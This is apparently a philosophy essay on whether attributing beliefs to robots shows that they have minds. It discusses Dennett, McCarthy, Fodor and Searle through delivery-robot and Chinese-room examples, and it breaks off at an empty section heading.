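On Dennett's later view, whether a robot really has a mind is connected to whether attributing one to it helps people predict what it will do. If treating the robot as a believer would keep giving good predictions in kitchens, corridors and lifts, then it has beliefs. So an experiment comparing people who attribute beliefs to a complicated robot with people who think only about its program would give some evidence about whether the robot has a mind, as well as about how best to predict it.

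A single prediction tells us very little about whether a robot has beliefs, though. The bystander who foresaw the crash could have been lucky. The bystander who expected the robot to stop was wrong, but this doesn't count against its having beliefs, because he attributed the wrong ones. For Dennett, whether it has beliefs depends on how well the best interpretation would predict its behaviour over time, even if nobody has thought of that interpretation yet. It doesn't depend on people's opinions about robots. Most of the Swedish adults in the 2026 pilot survey said that today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, and on Dennett's view they could be wrong about a robot whose behaviour they predict every day.

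Dennett doesn't say how many predictions are enough, or how varied they have to be. A robot that only rolls and brakes is a poor candidate for having a mind, because attributing to it the belief that the way is clear predicts little except that it will keep rolling. Suppose a more capable robot finds the front door locked. It tries the side entrance, tells the customer it will be late, and goes straight to the side entrance the next day. An observer can predict all of this by attributing to the robot the belief that the front door is locked. To predict it without attributing that belief, an engineer would have to explain how the robot plans its route, when it sends messages and what it stores overnight.

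The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a similar test, which he calls the unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, but in all of them the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. For Bennett, this is when talk of wanting and thinking gives us an understanding that we couldn't get from the mechanism. The more capable robot might well pass his test.

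### The thermostat

The thermostat is the standard counterexample, but some defenders of machine minds have accepted that it has beliefs. John McCarthy, a computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict it or repair it.

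McCarthy recognised that ascribing beliefs is easiest for a thermostat, because we know exactly how it works, but most useful for machines we understand poorly. Even someone who has a program's complete listing may not be able to observe its current state, and simulating the program together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. A technician can also use beliefs to find a fault. She might say that the delivery robot falsely believes the way is clear, then look for the part of the program that represents this belief and for what caused it.

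McCarthy also tried to say what would make an ascription correct. For a machine of known structure, one can write down which beliefs go with which internal states, but he doubted that anyone could do this for every machine in every environment. Instead, he proposed criteria for judging a given way of assigning beliefs to a machine by whether it agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe. Dennett's standard is stricter here, because he asks which assignment predicts best. McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs mostly concern the limits of what people can know and calculate, and he thought ascribing them might never be logically required, even for humans. Nozick's Martians could accept all of that and still deny that anyone has beliefs.

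Dennett accepts that the thermostat is an intentional system, but he thinks that crediting it with even half a dozen beliefs about rooms and boilers would be too generous. The thermostat has no concept of heat. If someone connected the same mechanism to different equipment, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, it can believe that something is too much one way or the other.

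He then imagines engineers improving the device. They give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that it can be told the room is cold, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler fuel, finds the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without internal changes, and makes its states more definitely about heat and about this room. Eventually, Dennett thinks, we can say that it has beliefs about them.

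Dennett sees "no magic moment" in this progression. He puts household robots somewhere between the thermostat and people, with more demanding representations of the world than even a fancy thermostat has. He also thinks the order of discovery matters. We first find that the intentional stance works on a machine and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations, rather than finding representations inside it and concluding that it has beliefs.

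The improvements to the thermostat explain why it seems absurd to say that the simple one believes anything. We learn almost nothing from calling it a believer that we didn't already know from its one switch. Bennett's condition also excludes the simple thermostat, because a single mechanism accounts for everything it does. The improvements may not persuade someone who finds it absurd that any thermostat has beliefs, but a critic who wants to exclude the improved thermostat too needs another reason, such as Searle's view that its states are about anything only because its users treat them that way.

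### Treating a robot as if it had beliefs

Dennett's view can be mistaken for the claim that a robot's beliefs are only a useful fiction. In 1971 he wrote that people may find it necessary to treat a complex machine "as if it had beliefs and desires", which can suggest that the machine doesn't really have any. One abstract of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance* describes the stance as "essentially a heuristic", or rule of thumb. On this reading, successful predictions show only that the fiction is useful.

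Dennett rejects this reading in *True Believers*, but his first argument there is weak. He lists things that people predict from the intentional stance, including clams, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that it is spring, and lightning that "wants" to find the best way to ground. He grants that some of these attributions are only metaphors or worse. But he thinks that separating the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as if they did would be an endless task, or one we could finish only by decree. That may be so, but a distinction can be real even if it is hard to draw, and most people are confident that lightning doesn't really have beliefs.

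Dennett's better comparison is his argument that beliefs are like centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a physical part of an object, and philosophers disagree about whether such points are real or only useful fictions. Dennett thinks we should take them seriously because they help to describe real forces. He contrasts them with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which he can define just as precisely but which has no use. He calls his view of beliefs a "mild realism".

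If Dennett is right, the fictionalist in Datteri's taxonomy could be wrong about what she is doing. Suppose she tells herself a story in which a robot likes her and remembers where she keeps the fruit, and for years she uses the story to predict the robot's behavior correctly. Dennett would say she has been describing the robot's real beliefs and desires, even though she thinks she made them up.

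Dennett rejects the objection that a pattern, unlike a real belief, can't make anything happen. His example is a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign would draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by would come to believe that lunch was free. Changing the colour of the letters would make less difference than changing what people take them to mean. Since we can change the belief and see the behaviour change with it, he thinks the belief is a cause in the ordinary scientific sense. The same goes for a robot that stops at a glass door once the building's computer has told it that the door is there.

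### Whether the mind depends on the observer

Dennett holds that whether a robot has beliefs doesn't depend on who is predicting it. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but he says that how well it would work if they did is "perfectly objective". A clever engineer may be able to predict the robot without mentioning beliefs when a passer-by can't, but the engineer's skill doesn't change how well the passer-by's method works. This is his reply to the objection that his view seems to give the robot beliefs for the passer-by and none for the engineer, a result he agrees would be intolerable.

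Richard Rorty, as Dennett describes him, holds that the pattern exists only in the observer's mind. People who predict one another from beliefs and desires might be encouraging each other in a popular game, as astrologers do. Dennett replies that people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns to others, but never by betting on them. Whether a robot rolls into a glass door does not depend on bystanders agreeing about what it believes.

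The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker made a more specific complaint in 1987, which Vermaas and colleagues summarise. On Dennett's account, we attribute rationality when we take the intentional stance, so it should depend on the stance, whereas water freezes at 0 °C however anyone predicts it. But Baker thinks Dennett often writes as if organisms were rational in their own right. Dennett's later position suggests an answer. We choose whether to describe a robot as rational, but what the robot does determines whether the description fits. This helps only if being rational consists entirely in fitting the description, which Baker could fairly reply is the point in dispute.

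Dennett allows that what someone believes may depend partly on the observer. In *Real Patterns* he imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who predict a woman called Ella. They agree about most, but not all, of what she believes and wants. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown was right this time, but Jones may have been right just as often overall, and each can treat his own mistakes as noise. If their records stay equally good and neither can improve, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. There would be two real patterns, and the observer could choose between them.

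Suppose two nurses predict the behavior of a hospital robot that sometimes waits outside a ward. One thinks it dislikes crowds, and the other thinks it often believes the ward is closed. They usually expect the same thing, and when they disagree, each is right about half the time. Dennett would allow that both may have found a real pattern and that no further fact makes one nurse's explanation the right one.

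This is harder to accept for a robot than for Ella, because an engineer can open the robot and read its logs. She may find a record marking the ward as closed, and nothing about crowds. Dennett can say she is now predicting the robot from the design stance, where a closer look will always reveal more, while Fodor would say she has found out what the robot believes.

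## Fodor's view that successful prediction is evidence of inner causes

In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor (1987) imagines that a stranger telephones his New York office from Arizona and asks whether he would like to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor says yes and promises to arrive on the 3 p.m. flight. Some days later he gets off the plane, and the stranger is there to meet him. From the few words they exchanged, each worked out what the other intended to do, expected him to do it, and so correctly predicted where he would be at a particular hour.

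Fodor thinks people rarely notice how well commonsense psychology, our everyday reasoning about beliefs and desires, predicts behavior, because only the failures attract attention. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Hermia finds that her lover Lysander has left her alone in a wood at night. She reasons that he would never have gone willingly, so his rival Demetrius has probably killed him. She is wrong because she couldn't have known that fairies had interfered. Fodor admits that nobody can quantify the successes, but says that physics is no help in predicting where he will be next Thursday, and that the best way to find out is to ask him. He concludes that the predictive adequacy of commonsense psychology is "beyond rational dispute".

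### From success to inner causes

This success can support an inference to the best explanation. In such an inference, people accept a claim because it would explain what they observe better than any rival they know of, as when a householder concludes from gnawed packets that there are mice in the kitchen. The argument has four steps:

1. People predict one another well by attributing beliefs and desires.
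2. The best explanation is that what they assume about beliefs and desires is largely true.
3. They assume that beliefs and desires are about things and cause behaviour.
4. So there probably are states that are about things and cause behaviour.

Fodor comes closest to setting out these numbered steps when he asks how the predictions could so often come true if the generalisations behind them were empty.

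Fodor is answering philosophers who think such psychological generalizations are empty. For example, someone who says he will be on the 3 p.m. flight intends to be on it, unless he is lying, or talking in his sleep, or speaks only Urdu and produced the English sentence by accident. Nobody can list every exception, so people add "all else being equal". The critics say the generalization then means only "he intends to be there, unless he doesn't", which nothing could refute.

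Fodor replies that geologists do the same. A meandering river erodes its outside bank, all else being equal. It won't if the river freezes or somebody builds a concrete wall along the bank, and a geologist can't list every such exception in the vocabulary of geology. The generalisation is still informative about rivers. This is a good reply to the charge of emptiness, though a generalisation can be informative and still be false.

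Fodor also thinks that commonsense psychology is deep, unlike a rule of thumb such as "red at night, sailor's delight". Hermia assumes that Demetrius wants her, believes he can't have her while Lysander lives, and believes he can do something about it. She then relies on a principle much more general than a rule that rivals in love kill each other. If someone wants P, believes that P won't happen unless Q, and believes he can bring about Q, then, all else being equal, he tries to bring about Q.

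The principle applies to any P and Q. In the airport case, P is giving the lecture and Q is catching the flight. For the delivery robot, P might be reaching the customer and Q going through the doorway. If nothing in anyone's head resembled what the principle describes, it would be surprising if people could use this one principle about unobservable causes in so many unrelated situations and usually be right.

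### What a belief has to be

Fodor stipulates three conditions that states must meet if a scientific theory that includes them is to count as accepting beliefs and desires:

- One can evaluate them against the world. A belief is true or false, and events fulfil or frustrate a desire.
- They have causal powers. They cause behaviour and one another, and events in the world cause them.
- The generalisations of commonsense psychology are largely true of them.

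The same state has to meet all three conditions. Hamlet believes that his uncle killed his father. The facts about his father's death make this belief true, and the same belief causes him to treat his mother badly. Fodor doesn't say exactly how much of commonsense psychology has to be right, only "some of it at a minimum; lots of it by preference".

Fodor's account of how anything could meet these conditions is the representational theory of mind, which consists of two claims. The first is about what it is to have a belief or other attitude:

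For any organism and any attitude toward a proposition, there is a mental representation that means that proposition, and a relation such that the organism has the attitude if and only if it stands in that relation to the representation.

- O is whoever has the attitude. Fodor writes "organism", but he also cites the doctrine that one could in principle make a mind out of almost anything.
- A is the kind of attitude, such as believing, wanting or hoping, and P is what O believes, wants or hopes.
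- M_P is a symbol inside O that means P.
- R is the way O uses the symbol. Fodor calls this having the symbol in one's "belief box" or "hope box". The boxes stand for different causal roles, not for places in the brain.

So a man who believes it will rain and a man who hopes it will rain have the same symbol in different boxes. The first man's symbol may lead him to take an umbrella.

Fodor's second claim is that mental processes are causal sequences of such symbols. When someone thinks "it's going to rain, so I'll go indoors", an occurrence of a symbol that means it will rain causes an occurrence of another that means he will go indoors.

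Fodor uses computers to explain how one symbol can cause another that makes sense as the next thought. Computers process symbols by their form alone, and he compares a symbol's form to the shape of a key, which determines the locks it will open. Suppose a machine contains the strings "A or B" and "not A", and a rule makes it write the string after "or" whenever it has a pair of this form. It writes "B". The machine applies the rule without using what A and B mean, but if the first two strings are true, so is the third. Fodor thinks this is how Sherlock Holmes's thoughts can both give him good reason to believe that the doctor used a snake and cause him to believe it.

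This account of processing goes beyond the first claim. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, Fodor had already separated the representational theory from a computational theory of how mental processes work. He accepts the representational theory partly because of successful everyday predictions, like the one about the airport meeting. He also held in 1987 that practically all psychological research on thinking relied on some version of the theory.

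### What an engineer would have to find

Suppose two delivery robots look alike and behave alike at doorways. In the first, the sensor's output goes straight to the brake, so the robot brakes when the sensor gets a reading and otherwise keeps rolling. In the second, a program uses the sensor's readings to mark each square of an internal map as free or blocked, and a planner chooses a route to the customer through the free squares. The sensor gets no reading from glass, so the program marks a glass doorway as free and the robot rolls into it.

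A bystander who assumes that both robots believe the way is clear will correctly predict what each does at all 20 doorways. On Fodor's view, she is still wrong about the first robot's mind, because nothing in that robot stands for a clear doorway. The second robot is a better candidate for having the belief, and an engineer could check whether it meets each of Fodor's conditions.

She would first check whether the mark can be true or false of the doorway. It seems it can, and at a glass door it is false. She could then change the mark to "blocked" without touching the sensor. If the mark causes the robot to roll on, the robot should now stop or look for another route. She would also check whether the mark combines with the robot's goals as a belief would. For example, when the customer is on the robot's side of the doorway, a mark that the doorway is free shouldn't send the robot through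 it.

Even a robot that passed these checks might not satisfy Fodor, who thinks that thought requires an infinite set of representations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he held that these representations have an internal structure much like sentences do. A map of free and blocked squares can't express the thought that the door will open if the guard comes back. The map's mark for the doorway also has to mean that the doorway is free, and it doesn't acquire that meaning just because a programmer typed the word "free". Fodor doesn't address what gives a symbol its meaning until later in the book.

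A symbol can guide behaviour without belonging to a belief. Fodor imagines a little man in the head who reads a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* and rings a foreman, who sends orders to the fingers. The person knows how to tie his shoes, but the orders are part of what his nervous system does, not something he thinks. Likewise, a robot's running estimate of its wheel speed may be a representation without being one of the robot's beliefs. Fodor gives no general rule for telling beliefs from other representations. He thinks he doesn't need one, because a science can support common sense about the central cases without agreeing with it about every case.

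### How success counts as evidence

For Dennett, behaviour that people can predict in this way over a wide enough range is all there is to having beliefs. For Fodor, it is evidence of something else, as gnawed packets are evidence of mice. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the same success would be without the inner states. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not-H) × P(not-H)]

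- H is the hypothesis that the robot has the inner states that people attribute to it.
- S is the success of their predictions.
- P(H) is how probable H was before anyone made the predictions, and P(H | S) is how probable it is afterwards.

Suppose H has a prior probability of 0.5 for the robot at the glass door. The bystander's predictions will come true whether the robot contains a map or only a wire from its sensor to its brake, so P(S | H) and P(S | not-H) are both 1. P(H | S) is therefore still 0.5, and her twenty correct predictions are no evidence about which kind of robot it is.

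The more capable robot switches to the side entrance when it finds the front door locked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of correctly predicting what it does that day and the next is 0.8 if it stores a representation of the locked door and 0.1 if it doesn't. Then P(H | S) is 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.89.

An engineer could still overturn this conclusion by looking inside the robot. If she found that an operator in a control room had been steering it, the probability that the robot had represented the door as locked would fall almost to zero, even though the observer's predictions had been correct. Dennett could accept this too, since the beliefs that explain the behaviour would be the operator's. But if the robot had acted alone and the engineer found no state that stood for the locked door, Fodor would deny that the robot believed the door was locked, even if everyone could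 still predict its behaviour by assuming that it did.

This is consistent with the independence claim, which holds the robot's dispositions fixed. An ordinary observer doesn't know those dispositions, so she learns something about how the robot behaves when her prediction is correct, and that behaviour is evidence of its causes.

### False theories that predict well

A critic can attack the second step of the argument with examples from the history of science. Someone who thinks the sun circles a motionless earth can predict sunrise to the minute, because the sun and the earth move relative to each other in the same way whether the sun circles the earth or the earth rotates.

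Some philosophers, called eliminativists, think that commonsense psychology is a theory of this kind. According to Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), eliminativists take "belief" and "desire" to be terms in a commonsense theory of the mind. Eliminativists hold that this theory is seriously mistaken about what produces behaviour, and that a mature science of the mind won't mention the states the theory describes. They conclude that these states don't exist.

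Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote Fodor's remark that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". But he doesn't treat this as proof that commonsense psychology is true, and he concedes in a note to *Psychosemantics* that a theory might be both indispensable and false.

Fodor's better reply is that the predictions succeed so widely. A mistaken theory can do well in the cases it was made for, but people use beliefs and desires to predict strangers in new situations. They are therefore probably right about something, though it is less clear that they are right about states with meaning, or content. Horowitz (2025), in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation*, argues that successful attributions do reveal part of the mind's architecture, namely its logical and syntactic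 structure, but that no states with content exist. If so, the capable robot's inner states would be connected in the pattern "if the front door is locked, use the side entrance" without being about doors. Fodor would need his theory of meaning to rule that out, since a structure without content might lead to the same predictions.

### The program that wanted its queen out early

Dennett raised a different problem with an example. The designer of a chess program complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early".

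Suppose a chess program's scoring rule favors positions in which its pieces can reach many squares. A queen reaches more squares in the open than behind a row of pawns, so the program tends to bring it out early, although no line of the program mentions this preference. An opponent who attributes to the program the belief that it should bring its queen out early predicts it well. If Fodor required a symbol for every belief that people usefully attribute, he would be wrong about this one.

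Fodor answers that not every rule a system follows has to be written inside it. At least some of a computer's rules can't just be written down and have to be built into the way it works. A computer whose rules were all merely written down would be like a blackboard with the rules chalked on it, and would do nothing when someone turned it on.

According to Fodor, a system must represent the contents of thoughts that occur as steps in its mental processes. His motto is "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The chess program compares possible positions to choose a move, so it has to represent those positions. It needs no symbol for the thought that it should get its queen out, because that thought never occurs as a step. If the program did consult such a rule before moving, the rule would have to be written in it. Similarly, Fodor says that the planets move in accordance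 with Kepler's laws but don't represent them.

This saves the theory but somewhat weakens the argument from success. The opponent predicts the machine equally well whether she attributes to it the belief about the queen or beliefs about where the pieces are, so her success doesn't show which of these the machine represents. At most it suggests that the machine represents something, and she would need the designer to tell her what. The same is true of a robot that people predict well by saying that it likes to keep to the left of the corridor.

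### From people to machines

Fodor's evidence comes mostly from people, and it may not carry over to robots. The psychological research he relied on was about human thinking, and people don't always predict robots well, especially when a robot's senses differ from their own, as with Pepper behind the curtain.

Robots also have designers, who may make a robot behave as if it had beliefs so that people can predict it easily. For example, they might make a robot turn its head towards a door before rolling through it, only to show passers-by where it is going. People would then predict the robot well, but much of their success would be due to its designers' intentions. We usually don't have to consider such an explanation when we predict human strangers.

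Fodor can reply that none of this depends on what a machine is made of. In *Psychosemantics* he notes that real computers process symbols through electromagnetic states, and that any physical property with the right causal role would work. A robot without neurons could therefore have the same kind of organisation as a person, and so could have beliefs. But an observer still needs a reason to think a particular robot has that organisation rather than a simpler one that produces the same behaviour.

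Komorowska-Mach notes in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* that people may say a moth flies towards a bulb because it "believes" the bulb is the moon. She thinks they are using "belief" as a placeholder for whatever in the moth guides its flight, and that they do the same with large language models. If she is right, the fact that people easily talk about a robot's beliefs is not evidence that it has a separate inner state for each one.

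### Whether beliefs are real

The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko rejects the argument from success even for people. In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), he holds that beliefs exist but are not real. He thinks they would be real only if having a certain belief were a natural property, roughly one that marks a genuine similarity between the things that have it. It may be correct to say that two people both believe the 3 p.m. flight is on time, even though their brains have nothing distinctive in common. On this view, a robot could have beliefs that are not real.

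As Komorowska-Mach reports, Posłajko reconstructs the argument in a blunter form than an inference to the best explanation. Folk psychology predicts extremely well, it posits beliefs, and the posits of extremely successful theories are real, so beliefs are real. He replies with Dennett's distinction between folk psychology as a craft and as a theory. People are skilled at predicting one another, but it doesn't follow that a theory about their inner states is true, just as a good cyclist may have a false theory of how she keeps her balance.

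Posłajko still thinks that ordinary people are realists, who treat beliefs as concrete causes of behaviour. Komorowska-Mach doubts it. People who say that a branch broke because it was windy don't suppose that there is an object called windiness. Komorowska-Mach thinks that people likewise grasp another person's outlook as a whole, and divide it into separate beliefs only because they have to put it into sentences. She cites evidence that infants of around 12 months understand actions as means to an end without representing beliefs and desires as adults do. She therefore distinguishes the skill that makes people's predictions succeed from the separate beliefs that philosophers call real.

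The infants show that some prediction doesn't require separate beliefs, but they are less useful for explaining how the stranger met Fodor at the airport. The stranger could do that only because he knew which flight Fodor intended to catch. He could not have worked out from a general sense of Fodor's outlook that he should come at 3 p.m.

In *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, Kalis also denies that everyday talk of believing rests on assumptions about what mental states are. She reviews anthropological work on communities whose members understand one another while hardly mentioning inner states. She concludes that Posłajko's arguments threaten philosophers who treat beliefs as causes, but not ordinary people's practices. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko stands by his account of what ordinary people assume. Curry raises a different objection in *Beliefs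 Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, arguing that any reason to say beliefs exist is also a reason to call them real.

In *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, Dewhurst says that Fodor and the eliminativists both mistakenly read folk psychology as a literal description of the mechanisms of thought, and disagree only about whether the description is true. Dewhurst thinks folk psychology is a coarse-grained description of the behaviour of whole persons. If he and Kalis are right, the third step of the argument fails, because the people who predict behaviour so well never assumed that beliefs were separate inner causes.

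Fodor could drop that step and still ask what explains the success. Whatever the bystander assumes about beliefs, something inside the capable robot makes it go to the side entrance, and Komorowska-Mach agrees that when people talk about beliefs they suppose there are genuine inner causes. She denies only that they suppose there is a separate cause for each belief. An engineer could test whether a robot has such separate causes by changing the stored state that seems to represent the front door as locked and watching what else changes. If the robot went back to the front door and otherwise behaved as before, Fodor would have the separate cause he was looking for. If it also began to misjudge corridors and forget its customers, it would be much harder to say which of its states was the belief about the door.

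## Searle's view that attributing a mind does not show that there is one

Suppose the engineer finds the separate cause Fodor was looking for, a single stored state that stands for the locked front door and sends the robot to the side entrance. John Searle would still deny that the robot believes the door is locked if all it does is run a program. He accepts that people find it natural and convenient to talk about what machines believe, but he thinks a program could produce all the behaviour they predict by attributing beliefs, even in something that understands nothing.

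Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues against what he calls strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He does not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the weak view holds that computers only simulate thought, though the simulation can still be useful, as weather simulations are.

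### The Chinese room

Searle starts from a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer that he didn't, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could give such answers too, because it stored general information about restaurants.

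Searle then imagines doing the program's work himself. He knows no Chinese, and he is in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. The people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", but he doesn't know this. He follows the rules and hands back symbols, which they call "answers". In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, which he does understand. To the people outside, both sets of answers are equally good.

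One can set out the argument in four steps:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle thinks a better program would make no difference, because a person could also follow its rules without understanding anything. He applies the argument to beliefs and all other intentional states as well. A program consists of rules about the form of symbols, but the belief that it is raining is defined by its content. A computer prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", but the symbol doesn't mean four, or anything else, to the computer. Searle therefore says that computers have a syntax but no semantics. Fodor agrees that computers process symbols by their form alone,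 but he thinks the symbols in a suitable system could still have meanings of their own.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's wider target is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether neurons or transistors play it. Searle accepts that machines can think. He says that brains are machines and that people can be described as running any number of programs. He denies only that running the right program is enough to make something think.

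### What someone outside can predict

Suppose a woman outside the room assumes that whoever is inside understands Chinese and has read the story. She correctly predicts that the answer to the question about the hamburger will be "no". She then makes the same assumption about English. If she predicts 20 answers in each language, she gets all 40 right, although on Searle's view only the English answers came from understanding.

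Success is equally likely with or without understanding, so it can't be evidence for either, as with the two delivery robots that behaved alike at doorways. An engineer could still look inside those robots for a state that might be a belief, but Searle thinks she could read the whole program in the room and find nothing that amounted to understanding.

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), adds an example about robots. Engineers build conscious robots for a production line because these can make finer discriminations than unconscious ones, but the robots are miserable. The engineers therefore design a replacement that behaves in exactly the same way but whose hardware, they know, can't produce consciousness. An observer would predict both models equally well. If the example is coherent, two robots can have the same behavioural dispositions and different mental lives. The independence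 claim has no content unless such a pair is possible.

Searle makes the same point by imagining a patient whose doctors replace his failing brain with silicon chips, a few at a time. In one version, the patient goes blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice report a red object in front of him. His experience eventually shrinks to nothing while his behaviour stays normal. In another version, his mental life continues, but he becomes completely paralysed and his doctors conclude that he has no mind. Some real patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome are fully conscious and unable to move, so a person can have a mind without any behaviour for others to predict.

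The paralysed patients are real, but the other cases rest on what we can imagine. Searle says the story of the two robots is coherent according to his "intuitions". Dennett could reply that if the replacements do everything the first robots did, the engineers haven't removed any beliefs. The examples are also about consciousness, and someone could grant that the replacements feel nothing but still think they know where the parts go.

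### The man inside the robot

At Yale, Searle heard an objection that he calls the robot reply. It holds that Schank's computer may have lacked understanding because it only took in and gave out symbols and had no contact with hamburgers. If the computer instead controlled a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it moved about and hammered nails, then according to the objection the robot would surely understand things.

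In response to the robot reply, Searle first points out that anyone who thinks a machine also needs causal contact with the world has conceded his point that running a program isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some that he hands out drive its motors, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves about as a result of its wiring and its program.

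The man could follow the same kind of rules inside the delivery robot. When its sensor gets no reading from the glass door, a symbol drops through a slot. He looks it up and passes back another symbol, which keeps the wheels turning. He doesn't know that he is in a robot or that it is about to hit a door. A bystander says that the robot believes the way is clear and correctly predicts the crash, but on Searle's view neither the man nor the robot has that belief.

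But the man's ignorance doesn't show that the robot has no beliefs. People who think a robot has beliefs don't usually think its processor has them too. The robot's symbols may be connected to doorways in a way the man can't discover from where he sits. Asking him can't settle whether that connection would give the symbols a meaning.

### The systems reply

An earlier reply, from Berkeley, applies this thought to the original room. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stocks of symbols. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. This in effect rejects step 2 of the argument, because the man alone doesn't run the program.

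Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand any Chinese. Searle says he is embarrassed to give even this answer, because he thinks it very implausible that a person and some bits of paper could together understand what the person doesn't.

A defender can say that the man now has two systems in him. He says no when someone asks him in English whether he understands Chinese, but when someone asks in Chinese, he writes symbols that mean yes. To predict both conversations, an observer would have to attribute one set of beliefs to the English speaker and another to whatever is answering in Chinese. On Dennett's later view, that might be a good reason to say there are two believers in one body.

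Searle replies that the English and Chinese systems aren't even remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He thinks people believe in a second mind only because the inputs and outputs are right, and whether that is enough is the point in dispute. He adds that his stomach can also be described as processing information, so it would have to count as understanding things too.

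Searle's argument about memorising is weak. He argues that if a man who has memorised the rules doesn't understand Chinese, no system inside him could, because it is only a part of him. But a part can have an ability that the whole lacks, just as a hospital has surgeons but is not itself a surgeon. Searle's argument that a stomach also processes information is less of a problem for Dennett than for someone who thinks that any information processing is enough for a mind, because supposing that a stomach has read a story about a restaurant doesn't help anyone predict what the stomach will do.

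Searle is more convincing when he accuses his critics of assuming that the system must understand. If they want to prove that it does, they need a reason besides its good answers. But a critic who only wants to block Searle's argument can say that the thought experiment leaves the question open. Searle claims that no program is ever enough for understanding, so he has to show that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and the man can report only that he himself does not.

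### Thirsty people, French sentences and dry lawns

In his 1992 book, Searle sorts the ways in which people talk about intentional states, using thirst as his example:

- A man who has had nothing to drink all day says truly that he is thirsty. His thirst includes a desire to drink, and he has it whatever anyone else thinks or says. This is intrinsic intentionality.
- The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". The sentence really does have this meaning, but only because French speakers use it that way. The same marks might have meant something else, or nothing. This is derived intentionality.
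- Someone says that his lawn is thirsty because nobody has watered it for a week. He is speaking figuratively, and the lawn has no desires. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, and he insists that it is not a kind of intentionality at all.

The delivery robot example includes each kind. The customer's wish for her parcel is intrinsic. The word "free" on the robot's map has a derived meaning, because a programmer chose it to mark clear squares. When a bystander says the robot thinks the way is clear, she describes it as if it had a belief. Searle thinks such remarks are harmless as long as nobody takes them literally. Datteri's taxonomy includes six people who say that a robot believes something is an apple, and Searle would correct only the realist.

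People say that an automatic door "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell" and that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. Searle's explanation is that tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to describe them in terms of our own mental states. We would find it just as natural if the tools had no minds, so he thinks these attributions prove nothing about whether they do.

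McCarthy was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. Searle replies, openly without argument, that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that a theory which denies this is false. He adds that for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, they would have to be capable of being strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. This seems to rule out thermostats. But many robots store a confidence level for whether a square on the map is free, which is at least a little like having strong and weak beliefs, so the list doesn't clearly rule out every machine.

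Searle argues that anyone who rejects the distinction between real and as-if intentionality would have to say that everything has a mind. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth, and water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest route. He quotes an article from the journal *Pharmacology* that calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ" with a "highly developed decision making ability", and asks whether anyone sees no difference in principle between the gut and the brain.

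Dennett can reject Searle's distinction without concluding that stones have minds, because attributing desires to a stone, like attributing beliefs to his lectern, adds nothing to our predictions. The gut is a harder case, because saying that it senses food and decides how fast to move the food along may usefully summarize what it does. Dennett would presumably place the gut somewhere near the thermostat on the scale, whereas Searle thinks it doesn't belong on the scale at all.

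### The causal powers of brains

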